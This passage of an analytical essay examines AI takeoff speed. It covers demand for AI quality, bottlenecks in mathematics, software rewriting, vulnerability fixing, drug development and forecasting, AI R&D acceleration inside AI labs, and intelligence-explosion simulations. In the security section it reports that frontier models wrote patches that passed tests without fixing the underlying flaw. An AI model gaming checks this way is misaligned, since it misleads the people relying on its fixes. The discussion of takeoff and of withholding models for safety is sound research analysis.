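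| $\gamma$ | $q = 1$ | $q = 2$ | $q = 4$ | $q = 8$ | $q = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 | 15.00 |
| −0.77 | 0 | 0.92 | 2.48 | 5.14 | 9.68 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Hao and Merrill assume that a model's quality rises with roughly the 0.3 power of its size and of its training data, provided both grow together. Doubling quality then takes about ten times the size and ten times the data, or a hundred times the training compute. Going from a quality of 8 to 16 adds 8 units to the top price if $\gamma$ is −1, but only 0.69 if it is 0 and 0.06 if it is 1. If $\gamma$ is 1, a company would have little reason to pay for the hundredfold increase in compute.

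Cheaper computing and better algorithms make larger AI models easier to justify. If each year a dollar buys 37% more computing and algorithms become three times as efficient, training spending can profitably grow under the model by at most 7.6-fold a year when $\gamma$ is −1 and 4.1-fold when it is 0. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year. Hao and Merrill conclude that this growth can be profitable only if $\gamma$ is about −0.77 or lower, meaning that buyers' interest in further quality is barely diminishing.

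The fivefold figure is growth in computing, but the limits apply to spending, so the two can't be compared directly. If a dollar buys 37% more computing each year, fivefold growth in computing requires spending to grow only about 3.65-fold. Using that figure moves the threshold to about −0.62. It also puts spending growth below the 4.1-fold limit for a $\gamma$ of 0, but that limit is probably much too high. When $\gamma$ is just below 0, where demand is slightly stronger, the limit from Hao and Merrill's formula is only about 1.4-fold. All these limits are upper bounds, so a company can stay within them and still lose money.

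Two other results are less affected by this problem. If hardware stopped improving, spending would have to grow as fast as computing, and fivefold growth would exceed the limit even if $\gamma$ were −1. If companies ran out of training data, better hardware would reduce what they should spend, because training the best model their data allowed would cost less.

The model assumes a seller with no competitors. It also assumes that better AI doesn't speed up improvements in hardware or algorithms, so it leaves out the value of better AI to its developer's own research.

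Nobody has measured $\gamma$ directly, and today's sales data can't show what it is for systems far beyond the current ones, because the data leave out customers who are waiting for something better. A drug company might pay a lot for an AI that could reliably design a working medicine, but it adds nothing to demand for models that can't. If many customers have standards just above what current models can meet, demand could climb steeply as AI improves. If most of the remaining work is like translation, demand could level off.

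## What finished work shows about bottlenecks

AI companies sell answers, but an answer is often only one step towards a finished product, such as a working program or an approved medicine. If the other steps are slow, answers can become much better and cheaper while the number of finished products hardly changes. Amodei's list of limiting factors suggests that the gains will differ widely between fields, and by late 2026 there were enough results to compare several fields.

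### Work that a computer can check

The most striking gains are in mathematics. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years nobody knew whether the speed of a smoothly flowing fluid could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents proved that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

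OpenAI's agents also solved a similar problem about fluids without viscosity, which took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or about 5,000 hours of agent time. The Navier–Stokes group used up to 880,000 hours of agent time, about 176 times as much, but less than twice the elapsed time. The comparison is rough because the Navier–Stokes agents started with the solution to the easier problem and switched to a better model partway through. Still, it suggests that a company can sometimes solve a much harder problem by spending more on agents, without waiting much longer. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model, with Navier–Stokes accounting for about $6.5 million.

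People still chose the problems, gave each group a version of the question, and passed useful ideas between groups. Some of the ideas may have come from people too. OpenAI began work after hearing rumours about two mathematicians who, it later learned, had solved a related problem. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, but it can't rule out that data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

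Famous successes also don't show how much more mathematics gets finished overall, since OpenAI announced no solutions to the other prize problems it had tried. But Navier–Stokes was not the only prize problem solved with AI. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

Software projects show where the time goes once writing code takes little effort. Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, was written in 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig. Its creator wanted to move it to Rust, a language that prevents several common kinds of memory error. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude did this in 11 days for about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would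 have needed about a year. They might have needed longer, since rewrites planned for nine months often take 18 or more, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

Claude added nearly 800,000 lines on the first day, compared with about a million in the finished version, though it later rewrote some of them. None of the new code worked yet, and getting it to run and pass Bun's tests took most of the other ten days. If Claude had written those first lines instantly, the project would still have taken about ten days, but a model that made fewer mistakes might have saved most of that time.

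Even then, Sumner didn't release the new version straight away. Eight weeks later it was still a preview, though Anthropic was already using it in one of its products. By then the team had completed 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 new faults.

The project relied on an existing set of tests that made more than a million checks and worked in either language. Few companies have tests like that, and a company designing a new product may not yet know what the right behaviour is. AI can relieve part of this bottleneck by turning an old program's behaviour into tests for its replacement, but somebody has to try a new product and say what is wrong with it.

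### Finding flaws and fixing them

In computer security, AI finds faults much faster than people can deal with them. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software vulnerabilities published in 2026 by 13 November. Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of what it is seeing to AI.

Anthropic runs one of the largest searches for software flaws, partly through Project Glasswing, which gives other organisations access to its Mythos model. The table shows what Anthropic (2026) reports had happened by 2 November to the flaws its models found in open-source software.

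| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Found by AI, not necessarily real | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Human reviewers had looked at only about one finding in six, and Anthropic calls their work "the rate limiting step". A model that found twice as many flaws would mostly lengthen the review queue. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the share of flaws AI found on one academic test rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

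Critics count fewer fixes than Anthropic does. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a review in which VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger gained 11,813 findings but 15 fixes in the eight weeks to 2 November. Fixes naturally lag behind reports, but even Anthropic's higher count is only 12% of the flaws it has reported.

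Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that these figures leave out software that companies fix themselves. Patching has gone better there. According to Anthropic, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies own the code and pay people to maintain it, while open-source projects often depend on a few volunteers. Some of these projects asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to respond, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

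Anthropic has tried to get around its own bottleneck with a service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them, but somebody still has to check the findings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received this way.

AI could also write the fixes. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tried this with ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complicated flaws and found that the models rarely fixed one completely without breaking something else. The models often added code that passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying problem. Tests were more useful for Bun because they could show that the new version behaved like the old one, whereas it is much harder to test that an attacker has no way in.

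This bottleneck seems one of the easiest to relieve. Newer models may write better fixes, and companies that depend on open-source software could pay more people to review the fixes. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws, so an AI that reliably predicted which flaws they would use could also spare maintainers a lot of urgent work.

### The years that AI saves in medicine

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein the drug should act on and to design the molecule. By early 2021, after about 18 months, it had a candidate ready for the safety studies that come before human trials. The company says this stage usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, so AI probably saved 1 to 2.5 years.

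The drug has since moved at a more ordinary pace. Researchers first tested its safety in healthy volunteers, then ran a 12-week trial with 71 patients. Patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost a little. The drug still has to pass a Phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators normally require before approval. Suppose it passes and wins approval in 2030.

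Approval would then come about nine years after the design work ended. AI would have shortened the whole timetable by roughly 10% to 20%, whereas Bun's rewrite took 97% less time than Sumner estimated it would take by hand. Even if a superintelligent system had designed rentosertib in an afternoon, patients would get it only about 18 months sooner.

Some of those nine years could be cut. Drugs often wait months between trials while companies plan the next one, raise money and get permission to start. AI could help plan trials and find suitable patients. In 2020, companies took the first COVID-19 vaccines from design to emergency use in under a year, partly because they ran stages in parallel and governments carried much of the financial risk. But the disease was also spreading quickly, so the trials soon had enough cases to compare. It usually takes months to see whether a drug is slowing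 lung scarring. Robots could speed up laboratory work before the trials, but they can't make a patient's lungs change faster. Regulators could accept an earlier sign of success, such as a blood test result, if researchers showed that it reliably predicted how patients would do.

Better AI might also produce more medicines without making any of them arrive sooner. If one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, and better design raises that to two in ten, the same number of trials will produce twice as many medicines. Rentosertib is only one drug and hasn't yet passed its final trial, so we can't use it to judge whether AI has improved those odds.

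### One more day of warning

Hurricane forecasts have a different limit, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small measurement errors grow quickly. AI has still improved these forecasts. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that its AI model could predict a storm's path at least a day further ahead than a leading conventional model, with about the same accuracy. If errors doubled every day, gaining a day would be like halving the errors in the starting measurements without adding any instruments.

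The model also predicted storms' paths very accurately when it was used during the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season. A storm's strength is generally harder to forecast than its path, partly because strength depends on small-scale processes near the storm's centre.

Chaos limits how far ahead weather can be forecast, but forecasters hadn't reached that limit. Nobody can tell from one extra day of forecast how many more are possible. More satellites and more flights into storms would help, but in a chaotic system even much better measurements extend the forecast only a little. Chaos is the closest thing to a permanent bottleneck in these cases.

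The value of the extra day also depends on what people do with it. A hospital that needs two days to move its patients may benefit greatly, while a family that won't leave whatever the forecast says gets nothing.

### Why most companies report no gain

Gains like these can take years to show up across a whole economy. US companies bought computers throughout the 1970s and 1980s, but productivity growth didn't speed up until the mid-1990s, and it slowed again in the mid-2000s. Growth in total output is a poor guide to what AI has achieved, because building a data centre counts as output even if the AI it runs never makes anyone more productive.

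For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the companies used AI, but 89% of executives said it had made no difference to productivity over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%. Executives expected a further 1.4% over the next three years, although 60% expected no effect at their own company.

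Slow adoption could explain much of this. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and US employees reported about 1.8. If AI makes someone 25% faster for an hour and a half, it saves about 22 minutes, or just under 1% of a 40-hour week. Even doubling their speed during that time would save less than 4%. But use was rising quickly. In the UK, the share of companies using AI grew from 61% in early 2025 to 71% by the end of the survey.

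Bottlenecks may explain some of the rest. A care home can use AI for its rotas and invoices, but spends most of its wages on people who wash, lift and feed residents. Better software won't do that work, though robots might eventually do some of it. UK information and communications companies, which seem well placed to use AI, reported the largest gain of any UK industry, at only 0.8%. Economists disagree about how much these limits matter. Yotzov and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will raise US productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and another that it could add 1.5 percentage points every year, though the two define productivity differently.

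The survey may also have missed some gains. It defined productivity as sales per employee, so if a law firm uses AI to write better contracts and charges the same for them, its measured productivity doesn't change. Executives also had to choose from five broad answers, so someone who thought AI had added half a per cent might reasonably have picked "no impact". But the survey is unlikely to have missed large, widespread gains. If AI had already raised output per worker by 10% at most companies, many executives would surely have noticed.

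Slow adoption is probably the main reason for the survey's results, because people used AI for too few hours for even large gains per hour to show up clearly. The survey also ended before the results from Bun and Navier–Stokes. As use grows, bottlenecks should matter more, because in the growth models the slowest tasks increasingly determine total output. Williams argues that the strongest reasons for scepticism are about how fast and how much AI will change the world, rather than the direction of change. The cases here mostly fit that view, because more AI, more money or different rules could loosen most of the limits, though at very different speeds.

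Small gains at most companies are also poor evidence that AI research is slowing. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as finding better algorithms, from the broad abilities that raise output across the economy, and point out that the narrow ones could accelerate alone. A long wait for broader gains could still slow AI indirectly, because companies that see little benefit may eventually stop increasing their spending on it, and AI companies need that revenue to buy computing.

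## Records from inside AI companies

AI companies use their own models to build the next ones, so their records are more direct evidence about takeoff than anything an ordinary customer could report. But the companies choose which records to publish, and they most readily publish figures about code.

### Code, tasks and speed

In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts AI's share of Anthropic's code in the low single digits, in percent, in January 2025 and at over 80% in May 2026.

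The two figures in the filing are hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code, the 10% written by people would be 4.5 times the entire 2024 total per engineer. For people to be writing no more than that total, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. That is consistent with "over 90%", but the filing may instead count code in two different ways. In either case, the share can't rise much further, so it won't be much use for tracking future progress.

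Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, meaning that Claude completed that work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues give the figure for March as 1%. To get the estimate, Anthropic sorted the work into 378 task categories, used its own models to rate Claude's part in each, and weighted the categories by staff time. A category that takes 10% of staff time therefore counts ten times as much as one that takes 1%, even if the smaller one is deciding what to train next. The models' ratings could also overstate or understate Claude's part.

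As in the growth models, the work left to people limits how much AI can speed up research, so neither code volume nor task share is the same as research speed. If AI does 90% of a project instantly and the other 10% takes as long as before, output rises at most tenfold, and writing 45 times as much code wouldn't raise that limit. By the same arithmetic, if AI instantly did 26% of the work, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead.

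People at OpenAI still do most of the deciding. High-level planning makes up only a tiny fraction of what its researchers' coding agents produce, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). People stepped in at least once in more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. AI judgement may be improving, though. In an Anthropic experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's choice of next step at difficult points in real research matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

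### How much research is in the code

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates how research output changes when researchers produce more code. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. In the simplest version of his model, research output rises with the square root of the amount of code. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, which would imply 2.83 times the research output per person.

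The company as a whole speeds up by less, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which overall speed rises with the 0.55 power of researchers' output if computing power stays the same. Under this formula, if researchers produce 2.83 times as much, the company moves 1.77 times as fast. To double the company's speed, each researcher would have to produce about 3.5 times as much.

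The table applies Kwa's formulas to the 8-fold figure and to the 45-fold figure from the following quarter. How well coding can substitute for other research work hardly changes the result for the 8-fold figure, but it does matter for the 45-fold figure.

| Elasticity of substitution between coding and other work | Output per researcher, 8 times the code | Output per researcher, 45 times the code | Overall speed, 8 times the code | Overall speed, 45 times the code |
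|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would now spend only about 4% of their time on code, because coding takes so little effort and the rest of the job slows them down. With an elasticity of 2, they would spend 96% of their time coding. A record of how Anthropic's researchers divide their time would therefore greatly narrow the range of possible elasticities, and probably be more useful than another count of lines of code.

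All of these figures could be too high, because a line of code may accomplish less than it used to. In an earlier METR trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If about 1.83 times as many lines now do the same job, the 8-fold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate of researchers' output falls to around 2. Researchers also write code they would never have bothered with by hand, such as a chart of how the tasks in a project depend on one another. Kwa's central estimate for the second quarter is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree. The jump from 8 to 45 in roughly one quarter strengthens these doubts, because it's hard to believe the typical new line was still as useful.

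### What staff report and what trials find

In a survey of technical workers published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that they typically thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and its speed by 3. Value may have risen less than speed because people use some of the time saved on tasks that weren't worth doing before. On one of the questions about value, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027.

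Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure, with a typical self-assessed gain in output of about 4 times, according to the system card Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. But the card puts the effect on the overall pace of progress "well short of" a doubling. In Greenblatt's formula, a true fourfold gain would speed up research about 2.1 times, so Anthropic either discounted its staff's answers or thinks the work depends less on researchers than the formula implies. There was reason to discount such answers, as METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed.

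People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In METR's first controlled trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR began a second trial that August with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Among the new developers, METR (2026) found that tasks took about 4% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more, so AI may have had no effect.

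The true gain was probably larger. A trial like this has to forbid AI on some tasks, and developers who rely on it heavily may refuse to take part or hold back the tasks where it helps most. METR thinks these selection effects were severe enough to hide the real speed-up, and it is redesigning the study. The trial also used tools from late 2025, before most of the growth in Anthropic's code. It therefore gives good reason to distrust self-reports, but it is poor evidence of how much AI speeds up research now.

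### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

How fast a company's models improve is a better measure of its research than how busy its staff feel. A small team spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of the company's staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

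The main evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

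The choice of index can matter as much as the choice of method. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos looked like about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, while outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's index fit the existing trend. His best guess is that the indexes differ because Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks. Those skills are the most useful for AI research, so Anthropic's index may track the feedback loop better than Epoch AI's does, but be less representative of AI in general.

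METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI's help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the original. If Claude did the 26% of work it leads instantly, the pace would rise to only about 1.35 times the original. Both figures can be right if most of the gain comes from AI assisting people, which is what METR found, according to Globaia. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

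Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's public wording had been more cautious. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in August the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. An unpublished version of that document put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

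If AI's help doubled Anthropic's pace of progress and then stopped growing, the pace would hold steady at the new level rather than keep doubling. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues think the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but is probably getting close. They rely on Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of a 9% gain per index point with the 15% needed for the feedback to sustain itself.

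### Selling computing or using it

Chips that are running AI researchers can't serve customers at the same time. At OpenAI, the share of research computing spent on internal coding rose 100-fold in six months, doubling about every four weeks. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but we can't tell from the growth alone whether it went from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

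OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or roughly $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 a day. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked.

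A company gains by giving another chip to research as long as that chip adds more to future profit than a customer would pay to use it today. Suppose one block of chips would earn $60 million over a month if it served customers, or bring the next model out two weeks sooner if researchers used it. If that model will earn $400 million a month more than the current one, the two weeks are worth about $200 million, so the company should give the block to its researchers. A second block might bring the release forward by only three more days, worth $40 million, so the company should use that block to serve customers.

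The calculation assumes that rivals will catch up on the same date whenever the model is released. If they instead take three months to copy it after release, an earlier release mostly brings the same profit forward, and research is worth less. But a better model also helps researchers build the next one, and the $200 million leaves that benefit out. A company that expects its models to greatly speed up AI research should therefore keep more of its computing power for research than a company that sees each model as a separate product.

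Using AI internally may also cost a company less than the list price. To sell another $600 of tokens a day, OpenAI might have to lower its prices for everyone. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, each extra dollar's worth of tokens sold adds about 33 cents to revenue, so the researcher's $600 of tokens costs the company about $200 in lost revenue. If the elasticity is 1, the company loses no revenue. But if customers are already waiting for capacity at the current price, it gives up the full $600.

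Sales still matter because they pay for more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets come largely from investors rather than current revenue. As long as investors are willing to pay for research, a company can keep more computing power for its own use than its sales alone would support.

OpenAI's records show that after it restricted work on its Astra models in August for security reasons, the computing assigned to them for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59% over the next week. About 85% of the freed computing went to work on other models. Researchers evidently had other uses ready, so the return to extra computing in research hadn't fallen close to zero. The figures don't show whether those uses were worth more than selling the computing.

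### Models that nobody can rent

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest of these can be released safely, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

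Customers therefore see where AI was some time ago. If the delay is constant, they still see the right rate of progress. If the delay grows, progress looks slower than it is. For example, if the public model is three months behind the internal one at the start of a year and six months behind at the end, customers see only nine months of progress in twelve. If the delay shrinks, progress looks faster than it is, and a burst of releases could look like an acceleration when the company was only releasing models it had already built.

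Mowshowitz reports that including unreleased models raised the measured speed-up at Anthropic from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He thinks the internal models rule out the view that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed, which someone could still have argued from the public models alone.

If companies keep their best models to themselves, market data will become a worse guide to research progress. A withheld model would bring in no revenue of its own, and customers would see prices fall and quality level off much as they would if research had stalled. The company would also lose the income and practical experience that customers provide, which could slow its research later. Outsiders would depend on inspections. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one from earlier that year, which covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta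 and OpenAI. These inspections require the companies' consent, and Anthropic also decided how much of the evidence from its inspection METR could publish.

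## From returns to takeoff speed

People who agree about *r*, the return to research, can still disagree by years about how long a takeoff will last, because its speed also depends on how fast research is moving when AI takes it over, how much further software can improve, and how long each new system takes to build. Whether other kinds of work speed up too depends on what the better AI is good at.

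### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden simulated what happens after an AI company automates all of its research. They assume that AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much thinking. They also assume that the company gets no more chips and that nobody pauses the work to understand a new system, check that it is safe or take legal advice.

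In their formula, having 30 times as many researchers who each think 30 times as fast makes progress about 15 times as fast, not 900, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to share the computing for experiments. The extra researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast, and the faster thinking multiplies that by 5.5. Surveys of AI researchers implied that software progress would become 10 to 28 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden settled on a lower range, from 2 to 32 with a median of 8, because weaker AI may already have made the easiest improvements by then. Weaker AI may have begun making them, since METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October 2026.

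Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, doubts that such a jump will happen. He expects AI to take over every task that someone can specify, while people keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to write down. He points to software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code. These companies release software somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether their users are better off. This is a good reason to doubt that full automation will follow soon after AI can do most research tasks. It is a weaker objection to the simulation itself, which begins only when no work is left for people.

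After the initial jump, the pace depends on *r*, which starts between 0.4 and 3.6 (median 1.2) and falls towards zero as software approaches its limits. If *r* starts at the median, progress speeds up until efficiency has risen by a few orders of magnitude, then begins to slow.

Nobody knows where those limits are. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate that a human brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations in its first 30 years. They assume that training the automated researchers takes $10^{28}$ operations, so AI could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it learned as efficiently as a person. People probably learn much less efficiently than is possible. An AI expert spends at most eight hours a day learning anything relevant to AI, while a machine could do so all day. From a list of guesses like this, they conclude that software could become between a million and $10^{16}$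 times as efficient. Chips and software together have recently given AI companies about ten times as much effective computing each year, so these software gains would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

The next table shows the results of many simulation runs, with values drawn from these ranges. The last column comes from a simpler calculation, without *r* or the limits, in which software keeps improving at its starting speed.

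| Progress, in years at the recent rate | Time it takes | Chance in the simulation | Chance if the speed never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounted for half of recent progress and more computing for the other half. With computing fixed, software must therefore improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one. Their range for the starting speed-up implies a 60% chance that it is at least sixfold.

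Over a year, the starting speed-up by itself gives nearly the same probabilities as the full simulation, because runs in which progress accelerates roughly cancel out runs in which it slows. But *r* matters a lot for bursts that last a few months. It would also matter over a year if we knew whether it was above or below 1. With an eightfold start and no acceleration, the first year would bring four years of progress. If *r* were 0.7, it would bring only about two.

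Three years of progress is a large step, about the time it took to get from GPT-2, which could write a plausible paragraph, to ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden also cite Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate of what six years of progress would do. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person, would end up with 30 million thinking 120 times as fast. The gap in ability between each of these and a top expert would be about three times the gap between a top expert and a typical one.

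They think 30 years of progress can't happen in one year unless software has far more room to improve than they expect or researchers find a very different kind of AI. They also warn against trusting the exact numbers, because several inputs are guesses.

### Why the length of each generation matters

In the simplest growth models, efficiency reaches infinity on a particular date if *r* stays above 1. These models treat improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made the AI researchers slightly better. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy each system before that system can help build the next one.

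Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this delay changes the result. If every generation takes at least three months, a company can build at most four in a year. Each makes AI better by a finite amount, so AI can't become infinitely good by any date, however large the improvements are. For the curve to have a vertical asymptote, the company would have to fit infinitely many generations into a finite time. Generation times must therefore shrink towards zero, and quickly enough that their total stays finite:

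$$T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots < \infty$$

Here $T_1$ is the time the first generation takes, $T_2$ the second, and so on. The table shows three patterns in which the first generation takes a year.

| Length of successive generations | Time for 10 generations | 100 generations | 1,000 generations | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year each time | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | never |
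| 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ ... | 2.9 years | 5.2 years | 7.5 years | never |
| 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ ... | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years | 2 years |

In the middle row, the thousandth generation takes less than nine hours, but that still isn't fast enough to produce an asymptote. In the last row, the improvements don't have to be large. If the first generation adds one unit of ability, the second half a unit, the third a third of a unit, and so on, ability still passes every finite level within two years. So the return from each generation can diminish without preventing an asymptote, as long as the total grows without limit.

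The simplest models leave out growth that is much faster than exponential but never reaches infinity. Suppose each generation takes three months and squares AI's efficiency. If efficiency starts at 2, it reaches 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then about 4.3 billion within 15 months. Ord argues that if there is an explosion at all, this kind is more likely than growth with an asymptote, because nobody is likely to reduce generation times to nearly zero.

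Some improvements take only seconds, such as rewriting the instructions and tools around a model. But these affect a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects their benefits to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change. Designing better training methods takes months, and developing new machines for making chips can take decades.

He uses this to sketch how an explosion might unfold. AI first improves exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over, generation times fall and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generation times can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, growth levels off as AI approaches some limit.

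The lack of an asymptote might make little difference to people living through the takeoff. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it again, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

### Training and testing

Chan and colleagues say that a training run for a leading model can take three months or more. They also calculate how fast progress would accelerate if *r* stayed near Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and nothing else slowed it. The first doubling of efficiency would take 4.5 months, and each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

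By then, though, a doubling would take only about two weeks. If a company began a three-month training run then, the run's methods would be at least six doublings out of date by the end. The company could instead keep improving an existing model after its main training run, or use its better methods to shorten training runs. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

Davidson and Houlden added training time to their simulation, assuming that it had to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled. In a typical case, the pace doubles after about five doublings of efficiency, so the company needs a sixth doubling to make up for the shorter training. Adding training time changed the probabilities by no more than two percentage points. But this result assumes that training can get as short as necessary. Five halvings would cut a three-month run to about three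 days, and Ord argues that the halvings have to stop at some point.

Testing can also set a minimum time for each generation. Suppose a company needs 12 weeks to train a model and 4 weeks to check that it is safe. If AI cuts the training to 1 week, a generation takes 5 weeks instead of 16, and even instant training couldn't reduce it below 4. The company could let the new model start work on its successor during the tests, but the tests are partly meant to determine whether that is safe.

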